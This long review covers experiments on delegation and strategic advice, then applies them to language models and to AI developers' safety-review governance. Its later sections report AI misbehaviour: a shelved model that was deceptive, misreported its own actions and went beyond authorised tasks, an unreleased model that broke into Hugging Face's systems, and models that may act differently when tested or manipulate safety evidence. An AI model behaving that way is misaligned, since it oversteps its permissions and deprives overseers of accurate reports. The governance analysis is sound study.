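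*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) extended Bartling and colleagues' method to subjects in France and Japan. Its treatments measured, within one design, how much of the value of control came from independence from others, power over them, and self-reliance, meaning the wish to carry out one's own decision. Subjects in both countries placed a significant value on control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either.

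This result seems to conflict with the Power Game's, perhaps because the two designs offer very different amounts of power. A player in the Power Game sets another person's earnings directly, while a principal in a delegation game affects the agent only through her choice of project. If people value power mainly when it is direct and leaves them free to choose, a delegation game may offer too little of it to matter. Most of the delegation experiments give the principal only a few actions, so a wish to make her own choice is a more plausible cause of their results than a wish to dominate the agent.

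These motives call for different remedies. If a principal wants to contribute to the choice, sharing it may satisfy her. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) studied an arrangement in which two people each make a decision and a lottery with equal odds determines which one is carried out. They conclude that such a lottery does not necessarily make people feel they have lost their autonomy. A principal who delegates fully has no chance of seeing her own decision carried out, and she may mind this more than losing a fair draw.

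### Trusting oneself or the agent too much

The quiz experiment shows that overconfidence can prevent delegation even when interests do not conflict. A manager who thinks she is better at a task than her subordinate will keep it and will not consider this a sacrifice. Some of Zhang and Bayer's principals likewise relied on how they rated themselves against others.

However, experimenters can easily overestimate overconfidence, because they often infer it from people's willingness to bet on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes two reasons why people may bet on themselves more often than their real beliefs justify. They may like their earnings to depend on their own performance, and they may enjoy saying something favourable about themselves or hope to impress others. Experimenters who overlook these motives will classify some of the taste for control as poor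 judgement.

People can also be overconfident about what they would have known without help. In *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, David Danz, Dorothea Kübler and colleagues (2015) asked people to predict results of the 2010 football World Cup and later to recall their predictions. Those who remembered their predictions as better than they had been also failed more often to delegate when they should have. Someone who thinks the answers were obvious all along is likely to undervalue an agent who can find them in advance.

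In cheap-talk games, the principal's skill matters less than her opinion of the agent's advice, and trusting the advice too much makes her less willing to delegate. In Cai and Wang's game at d = 2, a principal who takes the advice at face value expects to earn 110 points by asking for it and deciding herself, compared with 88.9 by delegating, so she keeps the decision. A principal who expects uninformative advice expects only 71.6 from deciding herself, so she delegates. Delegating is the better choice, since receivers who listened to advice actually earned 83.7.

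Lai and Lim's level-k explanation of under-delegation is similar and doesn't assume that principals value control for its own sake. It implies that principals would delegate more often if they learned how agents actually use their messages, at least when the bias is moderate.

In the card game, many principals kept control even though their own expectations favoured delegating, so wrong beliefs do not explain their choices as easily. They either failed to work out what their expectations implied or wanted something besides money.

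### When people are glad to delegate

People in some experiments delegate eagerly, although a general love of control would make them reluctant to delegate in every setting. In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) put people in groups of four. One person chose whether to divide some money equally, with 5 points each, or unequally, with 9 for herself, 9 for a second person and 1 for each of the other two. She could also leave the choice to the second person. In some treatments, the other two could then punish the first two.

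When the first person delegated the choice and the second person chose the unequal division, the recipients punished mainly the second person and largely spared the first. Bartling and Fischbacher conclude that delegation can shift responsibility and that this is a powerful motive for delegating. The first person lost nothing by delegating, because both had exactly the same interest in the unequal division.

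Some people delegate so that someone else makes a selfish choice for them, even when nobody can punish them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had principals either decide for themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hire agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, in many cases close to nothing. Principals could get the selfish result by hiring agents who would share little, without choosing it themselves.

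The blame experiments are compatible with a taste for control, because in them the agent serves the principal's interests at the expense of a third party. In the advice and delegation games described earlier, a biased agent costs the principal money and nobody outside the pair loses anything, so she has no blame to escape. Owens and colleagues also contrast the two kinds of study, since the chance to shift blame gives people a reason to delegate and the wish for control discourages it.

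Someone could easily have both motives. She might insist on choosing her own investments but be relieved when a colleague decides whom to dismiss, so no single measure of her willingness to delegate would predict both choices.

### Which motive matters when

A taste for control should lead people to keep authority when delegating would bring only a modest gain. In the two measurements above, people valued control, on average, at between 8% and 17% of what was at stake. In Cai and Wang's game, delegation would have raised receivers' earnings by about 9% at d = 1.2 and 6% at d = 2, though these percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on the 110 points from which the payoff formula starts. A principal with an average taste for control might reasonably turn down gains of this size.

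That taste for control is too small to explain all the under-delegation in the card game, unless people value control much more there. In one treatment, principals who delegated earned 30% more on average than those who kept control, and in another they earned 45% more. At least some of those who kept control must have underestimated the gain, disliked being overruled, or had an unusually strong wish to decide. A taste for control more likely explains the under-delegation that remained late in the 50-round version, where the predicted gain from delegating was only 17% and principals had had more time to correct mistaken beliefs.

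Misjudgement should matter most when principals get little feedback. A principal who never delegates can keep overrating herself or her agent's advice indefinitely. Experimenters could test for misjudgement by showing principals what others have earned under each arrangement. Those who had misjudged the game should then delegate more, while those who value control for its own sake should change much less.

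Keeping authority is most likely to be the right choice when the agent's bias is large, or when the agent has reasons to be honest that the benchmark leaves out, such as a strong dislike of lying. Even then, the principal has to use the advice well, and receivers at the largest bias in Cai and Wang's game failed to do so.

The wish to avoid blame should matter most when a decision harms other people who can see who made it. It can lead a principal to delegate whether or not the agent knows more than she does, so a high rate of delegation doesn't prove that people are using information well.

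Whether a principal who pays for control is making a mistake depends partly on whose money she spends. Owens and colleagues argue that people who lose money through overconfidence are clearly worse off, but those who accept a loss because they like control may not be. This is a good defence of an investor who loses money by managing her own savings but enjoys being in control. It is a much weaker defence of an executive who insists on making decisions that her subordinates would make better, because she enjoys the control while the company bears most of the loss.

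## Do the results hold for organisations, professionals and AI systems?

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums against strangers. They knew what every outcome would pay each player and usually learned the true state after each round. People in companies and ministries rarely give advice under such conditions, and the differences do not all shift the results in the same direction.

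Outside the laboratory, a receiver often does not know her adviser's bias. This could hurt her, as it may have hurt Minozzi and Woon's receivers when they faced two rival senders. It could also help her, as it does in Ottaviani's model when she is unsure only of the direction of the bias.

Receivers probably do better in the laboratory than outside it because they get feedback. They find out within a minute or two whether a sender misled them, while a company may never know whether a forecast was dishonest or just wrong. Even with this feedback, Cai and Wang's receivers learned little in 31 rounds. Senders might also lie more when they expect nobody to check.

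Colleagues often deal with each other for years, so an adviser has a reputation to protect and the receiver can judge the adviser by their record. Both should therefore do better than strangers. Two experiments modelled on organisations test some of these conditions, though still with students.

### Head office or divisions

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, studied an organisation with two divisions. Each division manager knew his own local conditions, a number θ between −1 and 1, and each division needed a decision d in the same range. A division lost points if its decision did not fit its conditions or differed from the other division's decision. When coordination was important, the first division's loss was

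(d₁ − θ₁)² + 3(d₁ − d₂)²

When it was less important, the 3 multiplied the other term. Under decentralisation, the two managers exchanged messages and each decided for his own division. Under centralisation, both sent messages to a principal, who made both decisions and earned the average of the managers' payoffs.

The principal wants the two decisions closer together than either manager does, so each manager has a reason to exaggerate how unusual his conditions are. A manager who expected her to believe him would want to overstate them by 25% when coordination mattered less and by 75% when it mattered more. A manager whose conditions are exactly zero has no reason to lie.

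The 238 undergraduates in Mexico City played 15 rounds, with new partners and roles each time. They also guessed the conditions they could not see, and lost points for wrong guesses. The guesses let Evdokimov and Garfagnini separate what people had learned from how they acted on it.

Overcommunication did not appear. People did not guess significantly better than they would in the most informative equilibrium in any of the four conditions, and they guessed significantly worse in one. Equilibrium messages can be very detailed in this game, which may have left little room for people to communicate more than they would in equilibrium.

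The decisions were much further from the theory. Evdokimov and Garfagnini calculated how much coordination would have to matter for people's decisions to make sense, on a scale from 0 (only local conditions matter) to 1 (only coordination matters).

| Who decided | True importance of coordination | Importance implied by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Division managers | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Division managers | 0.75 | 0.94 |
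| Principal | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Principal | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Division managers put too much weight on coordinating with each other, and principals fitted each decision too closely to local conditions. As a result, when coordination was less important, a principal making both decisions set them further apart than the managers did when deciding separately. This is contrary to the usual argument for a head office.

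The two division managers together lost an average of 1.90 points a round, compared with 0.51 in the most informative equilibrium. Poor use of information accounted for 94% of the difference and poor communication for 6%. When 60 other students played with both divisions' conditions visible to everyone, the distortions disappeared on average, so uncertainty seems to have caused them. Division managers were unsure what the other manager would do, and principals were unsure about local conditions. Both gave too much weight to what they were unsure about. Ordinary risk aversion explains at most 17% of the principals' error in simulations, but a dislike of not knowing how senders use their messages could explain up to half of it.

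Dessein's comparison between talk and delegation assumes that decision-makers make the best use of what they know. In this experiment nobody did, and the direction of the error depended on who had authority. A company that moves a decision from its divisions to its head office may therefore replace one kind of mistake with another, even if the messages are equally good.

### Agents who can talk freely

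In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025), agents lied far less when they could chat with their manager than when they had to choose from fixed messages. Each manager stayed with the same two agents for 18 rounds. Both agents knew which of five states had occurred, but the manager did not. Each agent needed an action from 1 to 5, and everyone lost heavily if the two actions differed. The manager earned the sum of the agents' payoffs, which was highest when both actions matched the state. One agent always preferred higher actions and the other lower ones.

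In state 1, for example, the agents earn 26 and 54 points if both take action 1, 32 each if both take action 3, and 38 and 10 if both take action 5. The manager's totals are 80, 64 and 48, so action 1 is best for the manager. The agent who would get only 26 from it has a clear reason to claim that the state is higher.

If the manager chooses the actions, she learns nothing and always picks action 3 in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random). Action 3 is also a safe compromise for agents who decide for themselves. Brandts and Cooper measured success as the share of the possible improvement on this compromise that each group achieved. The table covers the last nine rounds for 567 undergraduates in Valencia, and a negative figure means a group would have done better by always choosing 3.

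| Who chose the actions | Communication | Actions matched | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | None | 69.5% | −108.3% |
| Agents | Fixed messages between agents | 77.8% | −57.5% |
| Agents | Fixed advice from manager | 69.5% | −77.4% |
| Agents | Chat between agents | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Agents | Chat including manager | 90.9% | 2.8% |
| Manager | Fixed messages from agents | 99.6% | 6.5% |
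| Manager | Chat with agents | 100.0% | 44.3% |

Only managers who kept control and could chat did significantly better than the safe compromise. Their lead over managers who could chat but only give advice was not statistically significant, because results in the advice groups varied widely. Some advising managers persuaded their agents to match the state every time, while others barely spoke.

With fixed messages, each agent had to report a state, and 42% of the reports in the last nine rounds were false. Agents told the truth 88% of the time when the truth favoured them most and 25% of the time when it favoured them least. In the chat, only 1% of agents lied in a given round, and agents' honesty did not depend on their interests. Many said nothing about the state, but usually because the other agent had already reported it or the group was going to choose action 3 anyway.

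Managers also ignored some of the information in the fixed messages. When both agents reported the same state, they told the truth 98% of the time, but managers failed to act on the report in 18% of these cases. A manager who followed the agents whenever they agreed and otherwise chose 3 would have achieved 24% of the possible gain over the whole session. The actual managers did slightly worse than if they had always chosen 3.

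Chat differs from a fixed message in several ways, so Brandts and Cooper ran another treatment with a larger set of buttons. A manager could ask agents to report the state or to tell the truth. An agent could report at any time or not at all, insist he was honest, or call the other agent a liar. The rate of lying fell only to 29%, and groups again did no better than the safe compromise. Agents accused the other of lying after 79% of false first reports, but nobody who was caught corrected himself, and most repeated the lie. A direct request for the truth helped more, raising the chance that the manager learned the state by about 19 percentage points. Managers in the chat treatment hardly ever made such a request, so these requests cannot explain the honesty there.

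Free conversation itself therefore seems to discourage lying. Brandts and Cooper suggest that it may convey shades of meaning that buttons cannot, or make people feel closer to each other, but they did not test either idea. Free wording alone may not be enough, since they cite an experiment by Lundquist and colleagues (2009) in which senders who wrote a single message and received no reply still lied 40% of the time.

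Working with the same people did not ensure honesty. Agents with fixed messages often lied, even though their manager found out after every round. Brandts and Cooper also tried changing partners each round, but only with fixed messages or no communication, and found no significant effect on results. Nobody knows whether strangers would have been as honest in the chat.

These results favour keeping authority, but for a reason that is not in Dessein's model. The manager had two agents who disagreed with each other, so delegation created a bargaining problem as well as a loss of control. When the agents chatted without her, they usually reached an agreement, but only about a third of their agreements called for the best action in states where it differed from the compromise. A manager with one agent would not have this bargaining problem, but she would also lack a second informed person to contradict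 a lie.

### Professionals and higher stakes

The main experiments on advice and delegation used students or university subject pools, so they cannot show whether experienced managers, financial advisers or officials would behave differently. Professionals may have learned to discount a salesman's claims or to trust a good deputy. But they may also apply these habits where they do not fit, as Ioannidis's subjects did when a different level of conflict came up only occasionally. For example, an executive used to honest colleagues could be too trusting in the rare case where their interests diverge.

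Subjects earned modest sums, even for students. Brandts and Cooper's subjects earned an average of €19.90 for about an hour. Evdokimov and Garfagnini's subjects earned about 11 US dollars from the game, roughly the price of two 15-kilometre taxi rides in Mexico City.

Larger stakes could make principals more or less willing to delegate. Owens and colleagues found that people gave up control when the other option was clearly better, which suggests that a manager would delegate if keeping a decision cost her company millions. But Bartling and colleagues found that people valued control more when more money depended on the decision. The two findings are compatible, because larger stakes raise both the cost of keeping control and the value people place on it. To find out which grows faster, experimenters would have to multiply all the payoffs in a delegation game and leave everything else unchanged.

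*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), citing work by Lubars and Tan, reports that principals tend not to delegate very high-stakes tasks because mistakes would be severe and agents are unreliable. This reluctance is not under-delegation if the agent really is unreliable. In the laboratory games, by contrast, an informed agent who was given the decision to make could always carry out his choice correctly.

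Higher stakes could also change what senders say. A bigger reward makes a lie more tempting, but it also gives the sender more reason to work out how the receiver will respond. Brandts and Cooper made a related change, though they did not simply increase the amount of money involved. They raised the loss to both agents when their action did not fit the state, which brought the agents' interests closer together. Groups chose the best action more often, but free chat produced a larger improvement.

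### Language models as senders

Economists designed cheap-talk theory for people, but it applies to any adviser whose goals differ from those of the person being advised. That includes a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that a company uses to sell products. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes a continuing debate about whether language models reproduce, amplify or weaken human biases in communication.

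The preprint *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's uniform game. Four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models, which are built to work through a problem before answering. Each model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message. A statistical procedure replaced the receiver and estimated the state from each message, after being calibrated on the same model's other messages.

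Message scores in the table range from 0, if the messages reveal nothing, to 1, if they always show which twentieth of the range the state is in. The table omits Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its answers.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Score in that equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
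| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less information as the bias grew, as people do, but they still revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. They mostly stated a single number, the state plus the bias. Cai and Wang's human senders did the same when they named the action they wanted, but much less consistently. Instructing the models to maximise the payoff or to be honest made hardly any difference.

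This openness is not good evidence of honesty, because a model could not gain by hiding information in this set-up. The procedure estimated how much the model exaggerated and subtracted it, whereas a human sender may meet a receiver who believes the exaggeration. After this correction, a model that revealed everything had a loss of b², or about 0.014 at a bias of 0.12. If it had reported only the equilibrium intervals, its loss would have been b² plus the receiver's loss from vagueness, or about 0.050.

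Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium messages, but did not do so without being told the number of intervals. They may have recalled the textbook formula instead of working it out. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash used the right partition instead in 9% to 35% of messages, and the other models rarely if ever did.

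The measured amount of information also depends on how the receiver reads a message. The original procedure used only the first number in each message, and at a bias of 0.01 it gave GPT-5.5's precise intervals a score of 0.170. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error by reading the messages, and a corrected procedure gave a score of 0.540.

The largest bias they tested was 0.12, at which an equilibrium with two intervals still exists in theory, so no model played a game in which babbling is the only equilibrium. The tests also covered only eight models, and they do not show how later models behave, or how a model behaves after training that rewards it for misleading people. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), whose work Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, simulated simpler programs that learned by playing the game repeatedly, and found that these also tended to reveal less as the bias grew.

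### Delegation by and to AI systems

There is less evidence on delegation than on advice. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which language models played both principal and agent. The principal chose a contract and the agent chose how much costly effort to put in. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and came closer to equilibrium when they deliberated more. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, principals had no such contracts and could only keep or delegate the decision, so Kirshner and colleagues' result does not show whether a model would delegate too little.

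A model that acts as an agent may also have its own bias. In an online shopping task by Phelps and Ranson (2023), also described in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a model's earlier training could override what the user wanted. Unlike a laboratory principal, the user has no payoff table showing the size or direction of this bias.

People may behave differently when they delegate to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people became less honest when they delegated to AI. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had earlier found a similar effect with human agents, when principals hired others to be selfish for them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, likewise reports that delegation can lead to more selfish behavior and even cheating. It also describes experiments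 in which people benefited from delegating to autonomous agents whose actions were limited.

People's reluctance to delegate in experimental games where a biased agent costs them money may therefore be a poor guide to what they will delegate to an AI system. They could keep decisions the system would make better and still delegate the ones they would be ashamed to make themselves.

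## What do the results imply for who decides on the safety of an AI model?

Before an AI developer releases a new model, some employees test it and report their findings to the people who decide whether to release it. As in the laboratory games, the testers know more than the people who decide, and the two groups may want different outcomes. But testers can often support their reports with evidence, and a bad decision could do irreversible harm. The experiments can suggest possible weaknesses in a developer's procedures, but none tested such a procedure.

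### Who reports and who decides

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the two decision-makers receive these comments with the report. They then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can continue. Afterwards they inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

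The Board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

At OpenAI, advice and decision are more clearly separate. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

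Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee may take part in these decisions, but the post does not commit OpenAI to involving them every time.

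OpenAI published guidelines for training in September. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, they call for dissenting views and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI still regards as an aspiration full *safety cases*, which are structured arguments from evidence about a model's risks.

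Outsiders can examine and criticise these decisions but not make them. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures.

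OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, each receives access to internal material such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI presented this as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that six companies signed in September. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement does not give them the same access as employees, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators.

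### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The release had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking first.

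Neither reason is a capability threshold like those in the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed such a threshold because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the company instead had to judge how much deception was acceptable.

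In this case, researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and the concerns reached OpenAI's leaders, who acted on them. But one success is weak evidence about the procedure, and this case may have been fairly easy. Altman called the decision to hold the model back part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason, and its researchers had little to gain by keeping quiet. A model that customers love but that endangers other people would be a harder test.

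The researchers' position in the company may also matter. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president in charge of both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In cheap-talk theory, people tell each other more when their interests are closer, so the safety teams might now be more open with research leaders. They might also come to share those leaders' wish to release models and then be less open with the board, though nobody has measured either effect.

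### Reporting a reason to stop

Agents in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's Amsterdam experiment were almost always honest when their interests matched the principal's, but rarely open when interests conflicted. In a safety review, the equivalent conflict arises when the reporting team has found a reason to stop but would prefer to go ahead.

A team's good overall record is little evidence of how it reports when it has something to hide. Suppose this happens in one review out of twenty, and the team reports truthfully in 2% of those reviews and 96% of the others. About 91% of its reports are then true, but it still hides 49 out of every 50 reasons to stop. A developer should therefore look separately at the cases where there was something to hide. After an incident, it can find out who knew about the problem beforehand and whether they told the people who decided. It can also plant a fault in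 a test model and check whether the warning reaches those people.

The laboratory finding is strong for that game, since it appeared at all three levels of conflict. It applies to an AI developer only by analogy, and the bias there may run in the opposite direction. Safety researchers may be more cautious than the executives they report to, which would give them a reason to exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it. In that case, silence is more likely when executives who want a release report to the board. Anthropic's Board and Trust receive the internal criticism together with the report, which makes it harder for executives to present only one side.

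Senders in the laboratory also did not risk losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Whatever the reason for a dismissal, employees who think reporting bad news could harm them are likely to report less of it. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one Board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

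### Advice from someone with a strong interest

At the highest level of conflict, both Cai and Wang's receivers and the Amsterdam principals would have done better to ignore their advisers. A board that hears from people with a strong interest in a release could protect itself by deciding beforehand what it will do if it gets no convincing evidence. An assurance alone that the model is safe would then not change its decision.

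OpenAI has since proposed something similar for the whole industry, as reported in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. For the first, they would have to show that they can monitor their models' behavior well enough.

The evidence for distrusting strongly biased advisers is mixed. In Cai and Wang's experiment, listening to them no longer lowered receivers' payoffs when the penalty for mistakes was smaller. Distrusting the wrong adviser can also do harm. At the second-highest level of bias, receivers would have lost twice as much by ignoring the messages as they lost by listening at the highest level. A board also has to guess an adviser's bias, which those receivers knew exactly.

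A more serious objection is that ignoring advice is only sensible if there is a tolerable decision to fall back on. Receivers in the laboratory could always choose the middle number, but a developer would have to hold the model back. Anthropic argues that this can be dangerous too, because if careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

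This argument may be right, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in continuing, so Anthropic's Board and Trust need to check it with particular care. They have an occasion to do so because they must approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

### Limits on what a team may decide

Restricted delegation lets the people who know a model best act on their knowledge, but limits their options. OpenAI's stages work somewhat like this. Researchers train and test models in *sandboxes*, sealed computing environments without live internet access, but they need a safety review before other employees can use a model for practical work.

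How much the principal gains from the agent's information under such a limit depends on the game. In Crawford and Sobel's uniform model with a bias of 0.2, the best cap gives her 65% of what she would gain from knowing the state exactly, compared with 52% under full delegation. In the Amsterdam game with conflict in 40% of rounds, the best limit gives her only 15% of that gain, but full delegation would leave her worse off than choosing without any information.

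These figures assume that the agent is selfish and the principal chooses the best limit. At that level of conflict, principals in the experiment earned more by deciding for themselves after receiving the agent's message than by delegating with limits. The experiment therefore supports limited delegation over full delegation, but not over asking for advice.

Setting a useful limit also requires knowing which options are dangerous. Principals in the laboratory experiments could see this in a payoff table, but OpenAI found out in July 2026 that testing could itself do harm, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that reserved only the decision on public release for senior managers would not have prevented this. OpenAI later restructured its research systems to cut the models off from the internet.

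### Facts before recommendations

Agents in Amsterdam concealed conflicts somewhat less often when they could only state facts than when they could only make recommendations. A board could apply this by asking for specific findings before it hears any recommendation. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it could ask how often the model and its predecessor had each misreported their own actions. A team can recommend a release without saying anything strictly false, but it could conceal these numbers only by lying or refusing to answer.

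Anthropic's Risk Reports must include test results and a description of the safeguards, along with an explanation of the company's conclusion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends recommendations to leadership, and complete safety cases would add the evidence behind those recommendations.

The experimental support for this idea is weak. The difference was statistically clear at only one level of conflict, and most agents concealed the conflict even when they had to state facts.

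Brandts and Cooper's results also suggest that a strict reporting form could backfire, since agents lied far less when they could chat freely with their manager. A meeting in which the board questions the testers might therefore work better than a form. No experiment has combined compulsory reporting of facts with free conversation, so it is unclear whether a board would gain from using both.

A team can also mislead without saying anything false, by running only the tests it expects the model to pass. Someone who has no stake in the release should therefore choose at least some of the tests.

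### Who may stop a release

Subjects in several experiments gave up money to keep control of a decision. If executives share this preference, they may keep the final decision on a release even when the safety staff would decide better. A company can reduce this problem by deciding who may stop a release, and on what grounds, before it has a particular model to sell.

Fehr and colleagues' card game is another reason to give testers some of this power. In one treatment, agents whom the principal could overrule searched half as hard as theory predicts. Testers who expect the company to release a model whatever they find may likewise look less thoroughly for problems. But testers are paid professionals, and many care about safety for its own sake, so the effect may be much smaller than among students looking for a winning card.

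thezvi argues for many veto points at different levels, including the board and the technical staff as well as senior managers. But a head of safety whom the chief executive can overrule is still only an adviser, however impressive the title.

Leaders can also weaken a power to stop by rewriting the rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version replaced this with narrower commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board must approve them, but the Board only has to consult the Trust. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models reached the framework's highest thresholds. Both companies may have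 had good reasons, but a promise to stop is stronger if the people it restrains cannot relax it on their own.

There is good evidence that some people value control, although only a minority paid for it in Owens and colleagues' experiment. We do not know whether executives at AI developers value it too, or how strongly. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment suggests the opposite danger, because people were glad to delegate a decision that hurt others and for which they would be blamed. An executive might welcome a safety officer whose approval she can cite if something goes wrong. Giving the officer more power would then do little good unless the company also recorded who made the decision and why.

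Whoever receives the power to stop a release may also enjoy using it, or be too cautious. Dessein found that a principal who keeps a veto over an informed agent usually does worse than one who delegates fully. But his model does not include catastrophic losses, and a developer may accept losing some good releases to avoid a disastrous one.

### Evidence that others can check

Much of a safety review is not cheap talk, because other people can repeat a test or read the records of what a model did. Anyone who gives a false report therefore risks being caught, and others can learn something even when a person reports nothing.

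Suppose a test gives a safety score from 1 to 4, and the team can prove the score but not fake it. A team with a 4 will show it. The board can then infer that a silent team has a 3 or less, which gives a team with a 3 a reason to show it too. The same reasoning applies to a 2, so a team that stays silent must have a 1. This works only if the board knows that the team has a score. A developer can ensure this by registering tests before anyone runs them. OpenAI's September guidelines also suggest storing records of its AI agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.

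The terms for OpenAI's outside assessors similarly let readers know about some omissions. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside the company for four months and study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers will then know that something is missing, but they may not know whether it is a trade secret or an unfavourable finding.

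Each of the four assessors also assesses a different subject. Lai and colleagues found that two biased advisers could inform a receiver well if each was reliable on a different question. But assessors who never examine the same subject cannot correct each other's mistakes.

Test results are also weaker evidence if the model can influence them. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models notice they are being tested. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A board that relies on such research is partly trusting the model to report on its own safety. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work show on a small scale why that would be a problem.

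### Losses that nobody can reverse

None of the experiments involved catastrophic or irreversible losses. A principal who made a bad decision lost a little money and usually played another round.

Changing one payoff in the Amsterdam game can change whether the principal should act on an agent's claim. When an agent claims that the state is 3, the principal can choose project C, which pays her 100 points if the claim is true and 10 if the agent is hiding a conflict. She should choose C if the claim is more than 52% likely to be true. If she instead lost 1,000 points by choosing C when the agent was hiding a conflict, the claim would have to be at least 92% likely to be true. At the lowest level of conflict, about 62% of these claims were true, enough to justify choosing C in the original game but far too few in the changed one.

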